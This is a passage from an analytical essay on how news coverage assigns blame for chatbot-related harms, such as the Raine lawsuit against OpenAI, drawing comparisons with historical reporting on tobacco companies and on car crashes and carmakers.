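Studies of AI coverage suggest that sources matter, though none isolates their effect. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Fehér and Nguyen, 2026) analysed AI coverage in three leading American daily newspapers and found a generally cautious tone, which was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Reporters may adopt the outlook of the people they quote, or stories that quote only developers or vendors may mostly cover product launches, which would be positive anyway. A positive tone also doesn't mean that a story blames users, and industry speakers rarely blamed them in the Austrian sample of AI news.

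The figures from Hudon and colleagues bear more directly on blame because they compare each article's type of evidence with its wording for cause. Of the 7 articles that relied on a lawsuit, 6 used "alleged" and none used "caused". Of the 8 that relied on family testimony, 2 used "alleged" and 2 used "caused". The numbers are very small, but the difference makes sense, since a reporter who summarises a complaint adopts legal caution along with the accusation, and one who interviews a grieving relative is more likely to adopt that person's certainty.

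### Harms that stay out of the news

News coverage of these lawsuits depends on someone finding the conversations. The Raines' lawyers wrote that OpenAI's role would have remained hidden if the parents had not searched Adam's devices. Other families may not know the password or think to look, or may find that the user deleted the chats. Companies can also restrict access. Garcia could not read her son's last messages, and Senator Cory Booker noted in written questions to Raine that some chatbot companies' terms call chat logs "proprietary data" and force disputes into private arbitration. A family that goes to arbitration files no public complaint for reporters to quote.

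Harms too small to interest a lawyer rarely reach reporters this way either. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of any award, so a case needs to be worth a lot of money. Alan Pryce, the invented bus driver, recovered after six days in hospital. His daughter might tell a local newspaper, but she would probably have no lawyer to explain how the app had been tested, and the reporter could easily write the story in which his loneliness is to blame.

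Many people who experience such harms describe them only to each other. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* analyses 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. The most common concern was difficulty controlling one's use, including dependence, relapse and attempts to stop. Users who describe their trouble as an addiction may blame themselves more than the company, and no lawyer is there to suggest blaming the product's design. Because the communities exist to discuss harm, the posts show what kinds of trouble people report but not how common that trouble is among chatbot users.

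Deaths dominate the cases that reach the news. Only one of the articles for which Hudon and colleagues recorded an outcome concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. The cases of Brooks and Irwin reached the news without a death, but their harms were severe, and Irwin spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals. People whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue, so reporters who find stories through the courts will not meet them.

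OpenAI has the best data on the cases missing from news coverage. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Tuquero applied this rate to Altman's figure of 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people a week. Hudon and colleagues found 36 cases in the news. ChatGPT probably did not harm most of the 1.2 million, and it may have helped some, but a reporter who wants to write a thematic story about them has to rely on numbers from the company the story might blame.

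## How tobacco coverage moved blame between smokers and companies

American reporters wrote about the dangers of cigarettes for about forty years before the companies' deceit became a large part of the story. Critics of other industries, such as food and guns, now treat tobacco as the model of a business that blames its customers, as Mejia (2014) notes in *Food industry messaging pulled from Big Tobacco playbook*. But tobacco companies at first denied that smoking was harmful, and made the smoker's choice their main public argument only in the 1980s, when smokers and their families were suing them.

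### 1952 to 1965: a danger without a culprit

In December 1952 Reader's Digest published "Cancer by the Carton", and dozens of other articles on the hazards of smoking followed. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Covering Cancer?*, other popular magazines printed almost nothing on the subject. In 1954 the heads of the largest tobacco companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Hill persuaded the executives to fund scientists instead of shunning them, and to use the results to create doubt, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

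Lori Dorfman and colleagues analysed 306 documents to study how newspapers, politicians and the industry discussed cigarettes between 1952 and 1965. *Framing health* (2013), a summary from Dorfman's own organisation, the Berkeley Media Studies Group, reports that the newspapers concentrated on the health effects of cigarettes and rarely discussed who should act. The few people who did assign blame divided it between smokers and the industry, and called on the government to step in.

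The industry hardly mentioned personal responsibility either. In more than three-quarters of its documents, it denied that cigarettes were harmful, and its spokespeople claimed that cancer had complex causes and needed more research. The companies had a reason not to blame smokers for their lung cancer, since doing so would have meant admitting that cigarettes cause it.

According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, US Surgeon General Luther Terry presented a report on smoking and health to more than 200 reporters on 11 January 1964. Dorfman and colleagues found that people argued in public about how the government should act, and that only the industry's internal documents questioned whether it should. Yet the measures of the time mostly educated and warned smokers. Warnings appeared on packs in 1966, and Congress left tobacco out of a packaging law that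 year, a drugs law in 1970 and a product-safety law in 1972. Smokers were therefore left with most of the responsibility for solving the problem, although few people had argued that they deserved the blame for it.

This coverage may have helped readers even though it named no culprit, because a smoker can act on a warning without knowing what the manufacturer did wrong. Between 1950 and the early 1980s, the rate at which Americans quit smoking tracked the number of magazine articles on smoking and health, most closely among the middle-aged. Other factors, such as doctors' advice, could explain the correlation.

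### Freedom, then informed choice

Pamela Mejia and colleagues followed news coverage of the tobacco industry from 1966 to 1991. In the early 1970s, Mejia writes, the companies described smoking as a personal freedom that regulation would violate. In 1977 they started using the news to argue that smokers were responsible for their own health. As more smokers sued, the companies presented smoking as an informed choice, leaving out addiction.

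The personal-responsibility frame dominated the tobacco industry's public arguments by the mid-1980s, according to Corporations and Health Watch's *Origins of Personal Responsibility Rhetoric in News Coverage of the Tobacco Industry*. The frame first appeared in 1977, before Ronald Reagan's presidency, which people often associate with such rhetoric. These findings cover what the industry argued in the news, and most articles did not necessarily blame smokers, since a reporter who quoted a spokesperson on choice might also have quoted a cancer specialist.

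Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) found in *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation* that the companies preferred the phrase "freedom of choice" to "personal responsibility". They used it in public relations to mean liberty, and in court to mean that people who chose to smoke were solely to blame for their injuries. A newspaper reader could agree with the appeal to liberty without noticing that it made it easier to blame smokers.

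The companies also pointed to smokers' character. In 1972 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's public voice, made a film suggesting that personality could explain the link between smoking and heart disease. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute*, the film claimed that aggressive, tense people were more likely both to smoke and to fall ill. Iyengar's viewers tended to find explanations in a person's character without prompting, and in this case the industry supplied one.

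Some journalists accepted the argument that smokers had made an informed choice. In the 1980s Michael Gartner, who edited Louisville's Courier-Journal and led the national association of newspaper editors, said that the public knew the perils and had largely decided to keep smoking. "The press did its job, the public did its," he added. Multinational Monitor (1987) objected that the public was not fully informed. Gartner's remark also defended his own profession, because newspapers would have been partly responsible if smokers lacked important facts.

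Swisher and Reese (1992) found far less coverage than the size of the threat from smoking would lead one to expect, and considered newsroom routines, public relations, advertising and the local economy as possible influences. In January 1976 Newsweek asked on its front cover what causes cancer and carried an advertisement for Viceroy cigarettes on the back. This does not prove that advertisers influenced the article, but magazines could lose money by criticising them.

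### The smoker on trial

The choice argument worked best in court. Tobacco companies won almost every suit by an individual smoker from the 1950s to the mid-1990s, according to *Casting blame on the tobacco victim* by Daynard and Gottlieb, lawyers who supported suits against the industry. Under the legal doctrine of assumption of risk, a defendant can avoid paying if the plaintiff understood a danger and freely chose to accept it. In most states, a jury can now weigh the smoker's fault against the company's and reduce the damages instead of denying them entirely.

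Daynard and Gottlieb point out that the companies took two positions that were hard to reconcile. They denied that cigarettes had caused the illness, but also argued that every smoker knew the risks. As late as 1998, the Tobacco Institute's vice-president, Murray Walker, testified that nobody had ever established smoking as a cause of disease. A lawyer can plead both positions in the alternative, but a juror may wonder how the customer could have known something that the manufacturer said was unproven.

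In 1983 or 1984, lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a firm that defended the tobacco industry, tested arguments in mock trials. Risi and Proctor quote the results in *Big tobacco focuses on the facts to hide the truth*. The plaintiff's chances improved when jurors concentrated on the safety of cigarettes and the company's conduct, while a verdict for the company was more likely when they concentrated on the smoker's choices and history. The lawyers summed up their strategy as "the well-prepared plaintiff tries us; we try the plaintiff".

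The lawyers had privately reached a conclusion close to Iyengar's finding on poverty. Their evidence is weaker than an experiment comparing two versions of one news report, because jurors who already sympathised with the company may have paid more attention to the smoker's choices. Still, the lawyers had a strong incentive to find out what worked, and the industry's lawyers have used the approach ever since.

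Risi and Proctor counted words in 318 closing arguments from 159 Florida trials held between 2008 and 2016. The table shows what share of each term's uses came from the smokers' lawyers, adjusted slightly for the length of each side's speeches.

| Term | Share used by smokers' lawyers |
|---|---|
| "customer" | 94% |
| "killed" | 85% |
| "product" | 79% |
| "cigarettes" | 53% |
| "smoker" | 44% |
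| "passed away" | 17% |

The companies' lawyers avoided words that connected the dead person to a seller. They spoke of a smoker who passed away rather than a customer who was killed, which would have implied a seller and a cause. They also used "he" and "she" far more consistently than their opponents, who preferred "they", meaning the companies. Reporters can also leave out the developer by making the chatbot the subject of a sentence, but the tobacco lawyers' wording left the smoker as the only person who acted.

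Defence lawyers could convey personal responsibility without saying "free choice". The smokers' side used the phrase 450 times and the companies' side only 32, because plaintiffs had learned to quote it against the industry. Defence lawyers talked about decisions and risks, and called relatives to testify that they had warned the smoker. If a wife had begged her husband to stop, her testimony showed that he knew the risks. In the mock trials, jurors had rated the family of Rose Cipollone, whose case the firm was preparing for, as the plaintiff's worst witnesses and the company's best.

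The companies also used news coverage in their defence. They hired historians to testify that a "deluge" of publicity had made everyone aware of the dangers, so their defence grew stronger with each warning a newspaper had printed. The same could happen with chatbots, since a developer's lawyers could cite any article about a chatbot death to argue that a later user must have known the risk.

Courts limit this argument by generally requiring the company to show that the plaintiff knew the specific danger that caused the injury. Someone who has read that chatbots make mistakes may not know that one could go along with a delusion for weeks, just as a smoker who knew that cigarettes were unhealthy might not have known how addictive they were.

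### Addiction and concealment

The industry recognised early that addiction weakened its defence that smoking was a free choice. A 1980 document contains the warning "We can't defend continued smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted'". Risi and Proctor attribute it to the Tobacco Institute, while Daynard and Gottlieb attribute it to Philip Morris, though the wording they quote is almost identical.

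Starting in 1994, plaintiffs' lawyers obtained internal papers showing that tobacco companies had long known nicotine was addictive while telling customers and Congress that it was not. Addison Yeaman of Brown & Williamson wrote in 1963 that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". A 1978 company memo acknowledged that very few consumers knew nicotine was addictive. Other evidence suggested that manufacturers controlled nicotine levels in ways that could promote addiction.

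These papers weakened the argument that smokers had made a free and informed choice, because addiction made the choice less free and the companies' concealment made it less informed. Most smokers had also started as teenagers, whom courts do not expect to understand risks as adults do. The companies replied that about 43 million Americans had quit. That is reasonable evidence that smokers had some control, but people also quit heroin, so it does not show that cigarettes aren't addictive.

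Two trials in 1996 suggest how much the evidence of concealment mattered. In *Carter v. Brown & Williamson*, the jurors saw evidence that the company had hidden what it knew about addiction. They struggled with the plaintiff's choice to smoke but found for the plaintiff. In *Rogers v. American Tobacco*, the jurors did not see such evidence, decided that the smoker had accepted the risk, and found for the company. Daynard and Gottlieb think the evidence of fraud may have been decisive. The trials had different plaintiffs and juries, so the comparison is only suggestive.

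The companies could show that smokers had heard smoking was dangerous, but most smokers did not apply general warnings to themselves. In a survey that Daynard and Gottlieb cite, only 29 per cent of smokers thought they had an above-average risk of a heart attack, and only 40 per cent thought they had an above-average risk of cancer.

Evidence against the companies didn't stop some smokers from blaming themselves. In the focus groups described in *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation*, some older smokers thought the industry had kept them uninformed, while one said "I can't blame the tobacco companies; it is still me." Another admitted smoking for pleasure but resented the manipulation. People can blame a company more without blaming themselves less. Some of Carro and Lagnado's experiments showed the same pattern with users and developers.

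### The settlement in the news

In 1997 and 1998, newspapers heavily covered politicians' debate over a national settlement between the government and the tobacco industry. Researchers coded 117 articles on national tobacco legislation that the Washington Post published between January 1997 and June 1998. Sixty-four (55 per cent) presented tobacco mainly as a problem of young people smoking, and none presented it mainly as a deadly product. The most common theme was the new revenue that a settlement would raise, which was a major focus in 52 articles.

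Another analysis covered 5,670 items from newspapers across the country in the same two years. Articles about the settlement reached the front page more often than other tobacco coverage, and frames hostile to tobacco outnumbered favourable ones by more than four to one. Newspapers could be hostile to the companies and still describe the problem narrowly, as one of teenagers and money.

Coverage that focuses on young smokers weakens the argument that smoking is a choice, because few people think a 13-year-old can accept the risk of cancer. But it leaves that argument intact for adults, who accounted for most of the deaths. Coverage of chatbots could have the same effect. The best-known victims, Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, were teenagers, and Character.AI responded with a restriction for under-18s that did nothing for an adult like Allan Brooks.

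The national deal failed in Congress, and in November 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states. They agreed to change their marketing and were expected to pay $206 billion over the first 25 years, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Surgeon General and the Search for a Safer Cigarette* (2017). Some later lawsuits drew news coverage that may have informed readers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center linked newspaper coverage of a suit over "light" cigarettes to a decline in misperceptions about their benefits among young smokers who read newspapers.

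Later local coverage was also mostly favourable to tobacco control, even though it was mostly episodic. *Characteristics of Community Newspaper Coverage of Tobacco Control* (Eckler, Rodgers and Everett, 2016) analysed 4,711 stories from all 381 Missouri newspapers, published between 2006 and 2011. Most covered local events and were positive about tobacco control, though more headlines were negative than positive. These results don't fit well with the idea that episodic coverage favours companies, although supporting a smoking ban in restaurants is not the same as blaming a manufacturer.

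### Why the blame moved

Haltom and McCann (2014) argue in *Litigation, Mass Media, and the Campaign to Criminalize the Firearms Industry* that the tobacco lawsuits of the 1990s succeeded because they changed what the news was about. Earlier suits were about whether a smoker deserved compensation for a known risk. In later ones, plaintiffs accused the companies of conspiracy and fraud, which gave journalists a theme of "corporate duplicity" to set against individual responsibility. *Criminalizing Big Tobacco* (2013), by McCann and colleagues, traces this shift through twenty years of media coverage.

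The companies' internal documents were probably the most important cause of the shift in blame toward them, because they provided evidence for accusations of deceit. Plaintiffs had obtained some of these documents in lawsuits they then lost. American courts require each side to hand over relevant papers before trial, a process called discovery, so a failed suit could still supply evidence for a later one. Whistleblowers inside the industry added to this material, and executives' denials at congressional hearings became steadily less plausible.

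State lawsuits also replaced the individual smoker as plaintiff. Attorneys general sought to recover what their states had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Because the plaintiff was no longer someone who had chosen to smoke, a company could not win simply by showing that one man had ignored his wife's warnings. The claims were also thematic, since they concerned the cost of thousands of illnesses.

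Second-hand smoke harmed people who had not chosen to smoke, which weakened the argument that smoking was a matter of personal freedom. In May 1990 the researcher Stanton Glantz presented an estimate that it killed about 53,000 non-smokers a year, and the New York Times gave the research a full page. It is less clear that this shifted blame to the companies, because a waiter who breathes customers' smoke may blame the customers. Chatbot users also seem to attract more blame when they harm someone else, as with false citations and faked images.

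Tobacco-control groups also worked to shape the coverage. ASSIST, a programme that operated in some states and not others, tracked newspapers from 1993 to 2000 and collected more than 124,000 articles, according to the National Cancer Institute (2020). Its staff could then compare coverage in states with and without the programme. But the document leaks and state suits happened in the same years, so the volume of articles alone is not enough to measure what advocacy achieved. Historians can describe how these causes reinforced each other but can only guess how much each contributed.

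### Coverage and the courts

Reader's Digest was publishing warnings about smoking in the 1950s, but smokers kept losing their lawsuits against tobacco companies until the 1990s. The delay suggests that stories about a product's dangers are not enough to make jurors blame its maker. The early stories lacked evidence about the companies' conduct, much of which came out later through the courts.

By the 1990s, lawsuits and news coverage were influencing each other. In Haltom and McCann's account, reporters used documents and accusations from the lawsuits, and the resulting coverage damaged the companies until settling made economic sense. They found more criminal-sounding language in the New York Times's coverage of the lawsuits than one would expect from its coverage of less litigious attempts to regulate nicotine. This supports the idea that lawsuits changed the news, although lawyers may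 also sue over the conduct that already looks worst.

In *Distorting the Law*, Haltom and McCann found that news organisations had sensationalised lawsuits and often portrayed corporations sympathetically, for example when a woman sued McDonald's over hot coffee. Tobacco was another of their case studies. Reporters covering a lawsuit can focus on the corporate defendant, but they can just as easily portray the plaintiff as greedy.

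Haltom and McCann studied coverage of the campaign against gun manufacturers from 1978 to 2005 and found that frames critical of the industry greatly outnumbered favourable ones, especially in articles about lawsuits. The manufacturers still won case after case. They had advantages that cigarette makers lacked, including a constitutional right to bear arms and the support of the National Rifle Association. A change in whom the news blames therefore does not by itself force an industry to settle, and chatbot coverage may follow the gun example rather than the tobacco one.

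### How far chatbots resemble cigarettes

The tobacco and chatbot lawsuits are most alike in their accusations. Plaintiffs in both accuse a company of making its product hard to stop using and of selling it to children. Cigarette makers controlled nicotine levels, and the Raines accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to keep their son engaged. Lawyers in both emphasize design to draw attention to decisions the customer had no part in.

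OpenAI's replies also resemble the tobacco companies', and they fit both senses of "freedom of choice" that Friedman and colleagues describe. Sam Altman argues for trusting adults in the language of liberty, while the company blamed the user by claiming in court that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT. Someone can sincerely hold the first view without accepting the second, so a reporter who quotes Altman on adult freedom should not assume he is preparing a legal defence. But both arguments served the same companies in the tobacco cases.

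There is much less evidence of what chatbot companies knew internally, because the Raines' lawyers had to write their complaint without OpenAI's internal papers. Discovery may change that. If it shows that a company knew of a serious danger and hid it, the tobacco history suggests that jurors and reporters will become much less interested in the user's choices. If it instead shows that engineers tested for the danger but underestimated it, the companies will still be responsible for their mistakes, but the comparison with Brown & Williamson will be unfair.

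Cigarettes harm a large share of the people who smoke them as intended and give them little in return. In the 1950s the industry could claim only benefits such as a "feeling of well-being and refreshment". Chatbots help people write, study and find information, and some of their disputed design features are useful too. A memory feature that stores personal details might deepen one user's delusion but save another from repeatedly explaining a medical condition. A reporter can call cigarettes deadly without qualification, but would have to say much more to describe a chatbot accurately.

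The size of the harm from chatbots is also unsettled. By 1964 the link between cigarettes and lung cancer was strong enough for the Surgeon General to endorse it officially. For chatbots there are a few dozen cases in the news and OpenAI's estimate of how many users talk about suicide, and neither gives the number of people harmed.

Tobacco spokespeople said that cancer had complex causes in order to obscure a link their own scientists could see. OpenAI's lawyers have an obvious interest in pointing to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, but suicide does rarely have a single cause, as Jonathan Singer told the New York Times. Reporters who learned from tobacco to distrust claims of complex causes will sometimes be wrong to distrust them in chatbot cases.

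Newspaper coverage that scared people into giving up cigarettes did them good, whether it blamed smokers or companies, but scaring people away from chatbots might protect some vulnerable users and deprive others of help.

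## How car-crash coverage moved blame between road users and carmakers

Cars are closer to chatbots than cigarettes are, in that most people find them useful and someone on the road has usually made a mistake when a car does harm. American reporters have therefore always had a person to blame for a crash. Until the early 1920s they usually blamed the motorist. Carmakers and motoring clubs then helped turn attention to the pedestrian, and by the middle of the century reporters usually blamed careless drivers. Carmakers attracted serious blame only in 1965 and 1966, and a federal safety law followed. Reports of ordinary crashes still focus on the people involved.

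### From the motorist to the pedestrian

*Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) reports that in 1910 most Americans, including many motorists, thought streets were not for fast driving. They held anyone who drove faster than a horse-drawn vehicle solely responsible for the results. Most city newspapers routinely, and not always fairly, blamed motorists for accidents and assigned pedestrians little or no responsibility. Juries did much the same. In 1923 a safety expert complained that the average juryman made the car owner pay "irrespective of responsibility for the particular accident".

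The death toll kept the subject in the news. Traffic probably killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and in cities about three in four of the dead were pedestrians. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Car interests paid for a large campaign against the plan, and voters rejected it by about seven to one. The public was angry with drivers, but the petitioners wanted to change the design of the car. This is an early case of treatment responsibility, the responsibility for fixing a problem, falling on a different party from the one blamed.

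The vote frightened the industry. George Graham of the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, complained that newspapers reported "Automobile Deaths" whether or not the driver was at fault. In 1924 the chamber started an accident news service. Newspapers filled in a form for each crash and returned it to the chamber, which drew its own conclusions about fault and sent back statistics and safety advice. Before the first forms came back, Graham had announced that in most accidents "the fault is with the pedestrian rather than with the automobile driver".

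Within months, people who followed accident statistics noticed a change of tone. Bruce Cobb, a magistrate in New York City's traffic court, wrote in November 1924 that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalking for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents. He suspected a "smoke screen" to hide the motor industry's shortcomings. The word "jaywalker" came from "jay", an insult for a country bumpkin. Norton searched five large newspapers for it and related words, and found them in 119 articles in all the years up to 1922, and 124 times in 1924 alone.

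There were other influences besides the news service. The Chicago Motor Club bought space in the Chicago Tribune to claim that reckless pedestrians caused "almost 90%" of collisions between cars and people. The Washington Star printed articles by the American Automobile Association (AAA) word for word under its own reporters' names. In safety campaigns, Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the middle of the block, and in New York a clown let a Model T hit him repeatedly while onlookers laughed. Norton also concedes that in a city like Los Angeles a newspaper's friendliness to cars might simply have reflected its readers' views. Nobody seems to have counted whom crash reports blamed before and after 1924, so the timing is strong evidence of the industry's influence but doesn't show how much any one method achieved.

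When workmen's compensation laws made employers responsible for industrial accidents, companies put up posters of "Otto Nobetter", a fictional worker who maimed himself every week through carelessness. Norton argues that the jaywalker later served carmakers in the same way.

The news service's statistics covered many crashes, as thematic stories do, but it used them to blame individual road users. This complicates the case for thematic frames. Critics of chatbot coverage often ask for more figures and fewer personal stories, but figures can protect a company if the company decides what to count. OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users are suicidal carries a milder version of this risk.

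### The careless driver

Carmakers did not defend every driver. Norton thinks motoring groups feared that the worst motorists would provoke rules for all the others, so to some extent they joined in mocking bad drivers. In 1922 the AAA offered $25 for the best insult for a bad driver, and the winner was "flivverboob", which did not catch on. Blaming a few reckless pedestrians and drivers kept blame away from ordinary driving and the car itself.

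Norton's later *Four Paradigms* (2015) divides American thinking about road safety into four overlapping periods: Safety First, Control, Crashworthiness and Responsibility. The Control period ran from the 1920s to the 1960s, according to UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*. Experts then relied on what they called the "Es", usually engineering, education and enforcement. The engineering mostly concerned roads, so an official could apply all the Es without considering how a car's interior injured people in a crash.

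When Congress took up car safety in the mid-1960s, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors at first blamed driver error and poor roads, according to an account by the University of Delaware. Drivers do cause most crashes, in the sense that a better driver would have avoided them, but the carmakers' argument left out why some people survived a crash and others died in a very similar one.

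### Nader, General Motors and the 1966 law

In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of putting style and profit before safety. The first chapter was about GM's Chevrolet Corvair, a compact car that Nader argued was prone to spins and rollovers because of its design. Pop History Dig notes that people were dying in Corvair crashes that involved no other car. These crashes suited his argument because there was no second driver to blame.

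Nader's book attracted little notice at first, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). It became a best-seller after a Senate hearing revealed that GM had hired private detectives to follow him. Senator Abraham Ribicoff questioned GM's president, James Roche, about the investigation on 22 March 1966. According to Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold*, Roche apologised and said the company had acted without his knowledge. Greg Daugherty writes on History.com that GM called the inquiry "routine" and said it had wanted to know whether Nader represented people suing over the Corvair.

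Reporters could cover this story without understanding engineering, because it had a victim, a wealthy corporation and an apology under questioning. It was also episodic, focusing on GM's treatment of one man, and it made the company look worse than crash statistics would have. Tobacco companies later suffered in the same way when documents showed what they had hidden. In both industries, reporters found it easier to cover how companies treated their critics or customers than to cover the hazards of their products.

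Traffic safety was already on the political agenda before the scandal. Ribicoff's subcommittee began its hearings in March 1965, eight months before the book appeared, and by the following March had held 11 of them, with 46 witnesses. President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for a six-year, $700 million Traffic Safety Act on 2 March 1966, almost three weeks before Roche testified. The scandal probably made it harder for the industry to weaken the bill, but nobody can say what Congress would have passed without it.

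Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September. It gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars and required manufacturers to tell owners about defects, which led to the modern vehicle recall. A companion law dealt with drivers and roads, so Congress acted on both explanations for crashes.

In 1972 the federal safety agency contradicted the book's most famous accusation, concluding that the early Corvair was no more likely to go out of control than comparable cars. By then the law was six years old. News coverage can push lawmakers towards a sensible rule even when its main example is doubtful, though the company in that example may be blamed unfairly.

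### The second collision

Nader devoted another chapter to the idea, already developed by crash-injury researchers, that a crash involves two collisions. First, the car hits something, such as a tree. A fraction of a second later, the people inside, still moving at the car's original speed, hit the steering column, windscreen or dashboard. The second collision causes most of the injuries, and its severity depends heavily on how the manufacturer built the car.

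The same driving mistake can subject a driver to very different forces, depending on the car's design and whether the driver wears a seat belt. Average deceleration equals speed squared divided by twice the stopping distance. In a crash at 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres a second, a driver whose seat belt and folding front end let them stop over 60 centimetres decelerates at roughly 15 times gravity, which a healthy adult will usually survive. If an unbelted driver's head stops within 5 centimetres against a rigid dashboard, it decelerates at roughly 180 times gravity.

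Separating the crash itself from the second collision, when the occupant hits the inside of the car, let reporters write about design without first clearing the driver. The older explanation blamed a drunk man who drove into a tree for both the crash and his injuries. Under the new one, he could be fully to blame for the first collision while the manufacturer was partly to blame for the second. The car's role in the injuries is also easier to check than the driver's role in the crash, because investigators can compare injuries in different cars at similar speeds and engineers can repeat a crash with a dummy.

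Courts took some time to accept that carmakers must design for crashes. In 1966, in *Evans v. General Motors*, a federal appeals court held that a car's intended purpose did not include collisions, even though the maker could foresee them. Two years later, another appeals court took the opposite view in *Larsen v. General Motors*, in which a head-on crash had pushed a Corvair's steering column back at the driver and injured him. It held that manufacturers must take reasonable care to limit injuries because they know that their cars will crash. The two courts disagreed about much the same question that divides the Raines and OpenAI, which is whether a company must design for a use that it did not intend but could foresee.

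Design can also be used to shift responsibility deliberately. *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004) describes a 1960s debate between "crash avoidance" (preventing collisions) and "crash-worthiness" (protecting people during them). Some advocates of crash-worthiness promoted devices meant to compensate for irresponsible behaviour. *Delegating to the Automobile* (2015), a Legal History Blog post, carries the abstract of a related article on attempts to put this approach into practice in the 1970s. The approach did not permanently settle who was responsible. Air bags had taken a burden off drivers, but in the mid-1990s critics said they had killed dozens of people, many of them children in the front seat, and safety campaigns gave parents a new duty to put children in the back.

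For a chatbot, the first collision would be a person's crisis, and the second would be how the product responds when the person tells it about the crisis. A reporter can accept that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, without deciding what caused them, and still ask how OpenAI had built the chatbot to respond over months of conversation.

The comparison with car crashes is limited because a dashboard does not cause a driver to leave the road, whereas a chatbot may help start a crisis as well as respond to it, as Allan Brooks's lawyers allege of his delusions. Researchers can test a chatbot with a simulated user, but they cannot be sure a real person would have reacted the same way. These tests therefore show a design fault more reliably than they show what the fault did to one person.

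### Everyday crash reports

In *Editorial Patterns in Bicyclist and Pedestrian Crash Reporting*, Ralph, Iacobucci and colleagues (2019) coded 200 American local news reports from February and March 2018, half about crashes involving pedestrians and half about crashes involving cyclists.

| What the reports contained | Share |
|---|---|
| A mainly thematic frame | 6% of articles |
| At least one thematic element, such as the number of local crashes | 16% of articles |
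| Any mention of road design | 7% of articles |
| No mention of the driver anywhere | 27% of articles |
| The car, not the driver, as the thing that hit someone, where the sentence mentioned either | 81% of sentences |
| A quotation from a planner, engineer or other outside expert | None |

Reporters relied almost entirely on the police. A police spokesperson denied that five crashes in one month were connected. Reporters who wrote that someone had crossed outside a marked crosswalk never said how far away the nearest one was.

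Ralph and colleagues argue that this coverage subtly shifts blame from drivers to the people they hit. They do not think reporters intend this. Newsrooms have lost experienced staff, so young reporters with short deadlines copy police reports, and the police avoid implicating a driver they have not charged. Reporters who drive to work may also sympathise with drivers.

The four researchers found sentences that name nobody as the cause, such as "a pedestrian was hit", in about half of headlines, and statements that the victim could have avoided the crash in a third of articles. They advise caution about both figures because they agreed poorly on these two items when all four coded 24 of the articles to check their consistency.

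The researchers' scheme for classifying sentences includes the pedestrian, the cyclist, the car and the driver, but not the carmaker. Their examples of thematic elements include road design but not vehicle design. Even critics of crash reporting, then, mostly want reporters to move blame from the pedestrian to the driver and the road. Yet a tall, blunt front end makes a crash more likely to kill a pedestrian, and some cars can detect a pedestrian and brake.

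Nobody has coded reports from before 1966 in the same way, so it would be wrong to conclude that nothing changed in fifty years. For the years in between, Ralph and colleagues cite a study of American newspapers from 1999 to 2002 and another of television news, which both found that most crash reports were episodic and left out contributing causes. A third study found that newspapers in four Midwestern cities almost always assigned blame, whether or not the investigation was over. *When a Pedestrian or Bicyclist Dies, do the Media cover it* found that neither pedestrian nor cyclist deaths regularly appear in the news, and that reporters were more likely to portray pedestrians than cyclists as victims, and women than men. Iyengar similarly found that how viewers assigned blame varied with who the poor person on screen was.

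### One crash in three versions

Tara Goddard, with Ralph and two other colleagues, then tested whether such wording affects readers. They had 999 people read one of three versions of a report about an invented crash in which a driver killed a man crossing a street. *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions*, a handout drawn from their 2019 paper, contains all three. In the first, typical of local coverage, the crash was an "accident", the man "was struck", and he was wearing dark clothing. In the second, a driver struck the man with his car, "accident" became "crash", and the dark clothing was left out. The third kept those changes and added that the man was crossing between a bus stop and a shop, that he was the eighth pedestrian to die in the city that year, and that three had died on the same stretch, which had fast traffic and too few streetlights.

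The table applies the same three treatments to another invented crash.

| Version | Report |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian-focused | "A 61-year-old woman was hit and killed on Harbour Road on Tuesday evening. Police said she was not using a crossing when the accident happened. The van stopped at the scene." |
| Driver-focused | "A van driver hit and killed a 61-year-old woman on Harbour Road on Tuesday evening as she walked home. Police said the driver stopped after the crash and had not been drinking." |
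| Thematic | "A van driver hit and killed a 61-year-old woman on Harbour Road on Tuesday evening as she walked home from a bus stop. Drivers have killed four people on this half-mile since January. The limit is 40 miles an hour, and the nearest crossing is 600 yards from the stop." |

In the experiment, the driver-focused text reduced blame for the victim by 30 per cent, raised blame for the driver and made readers more willing to punish him. In *Hey, Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims*, an extract published by Streetsblog USA, Goddard and colleagues explain that the thematic text slightly reduced blame for the driver and raised it for "other" factors. The thematic text also increased support for better pedestrian infrastructure, enforcement and lower speeds, and reduced support for an education campaign. Hannigan (2021), in *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes*,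 says the thematic text shifted blame from the pedestrian to the roadway. The two accounts are compatible if Hannigan was comparing the thematic text with typical coverage and Goddard and colleagues were comparing it with the driver-focused text.

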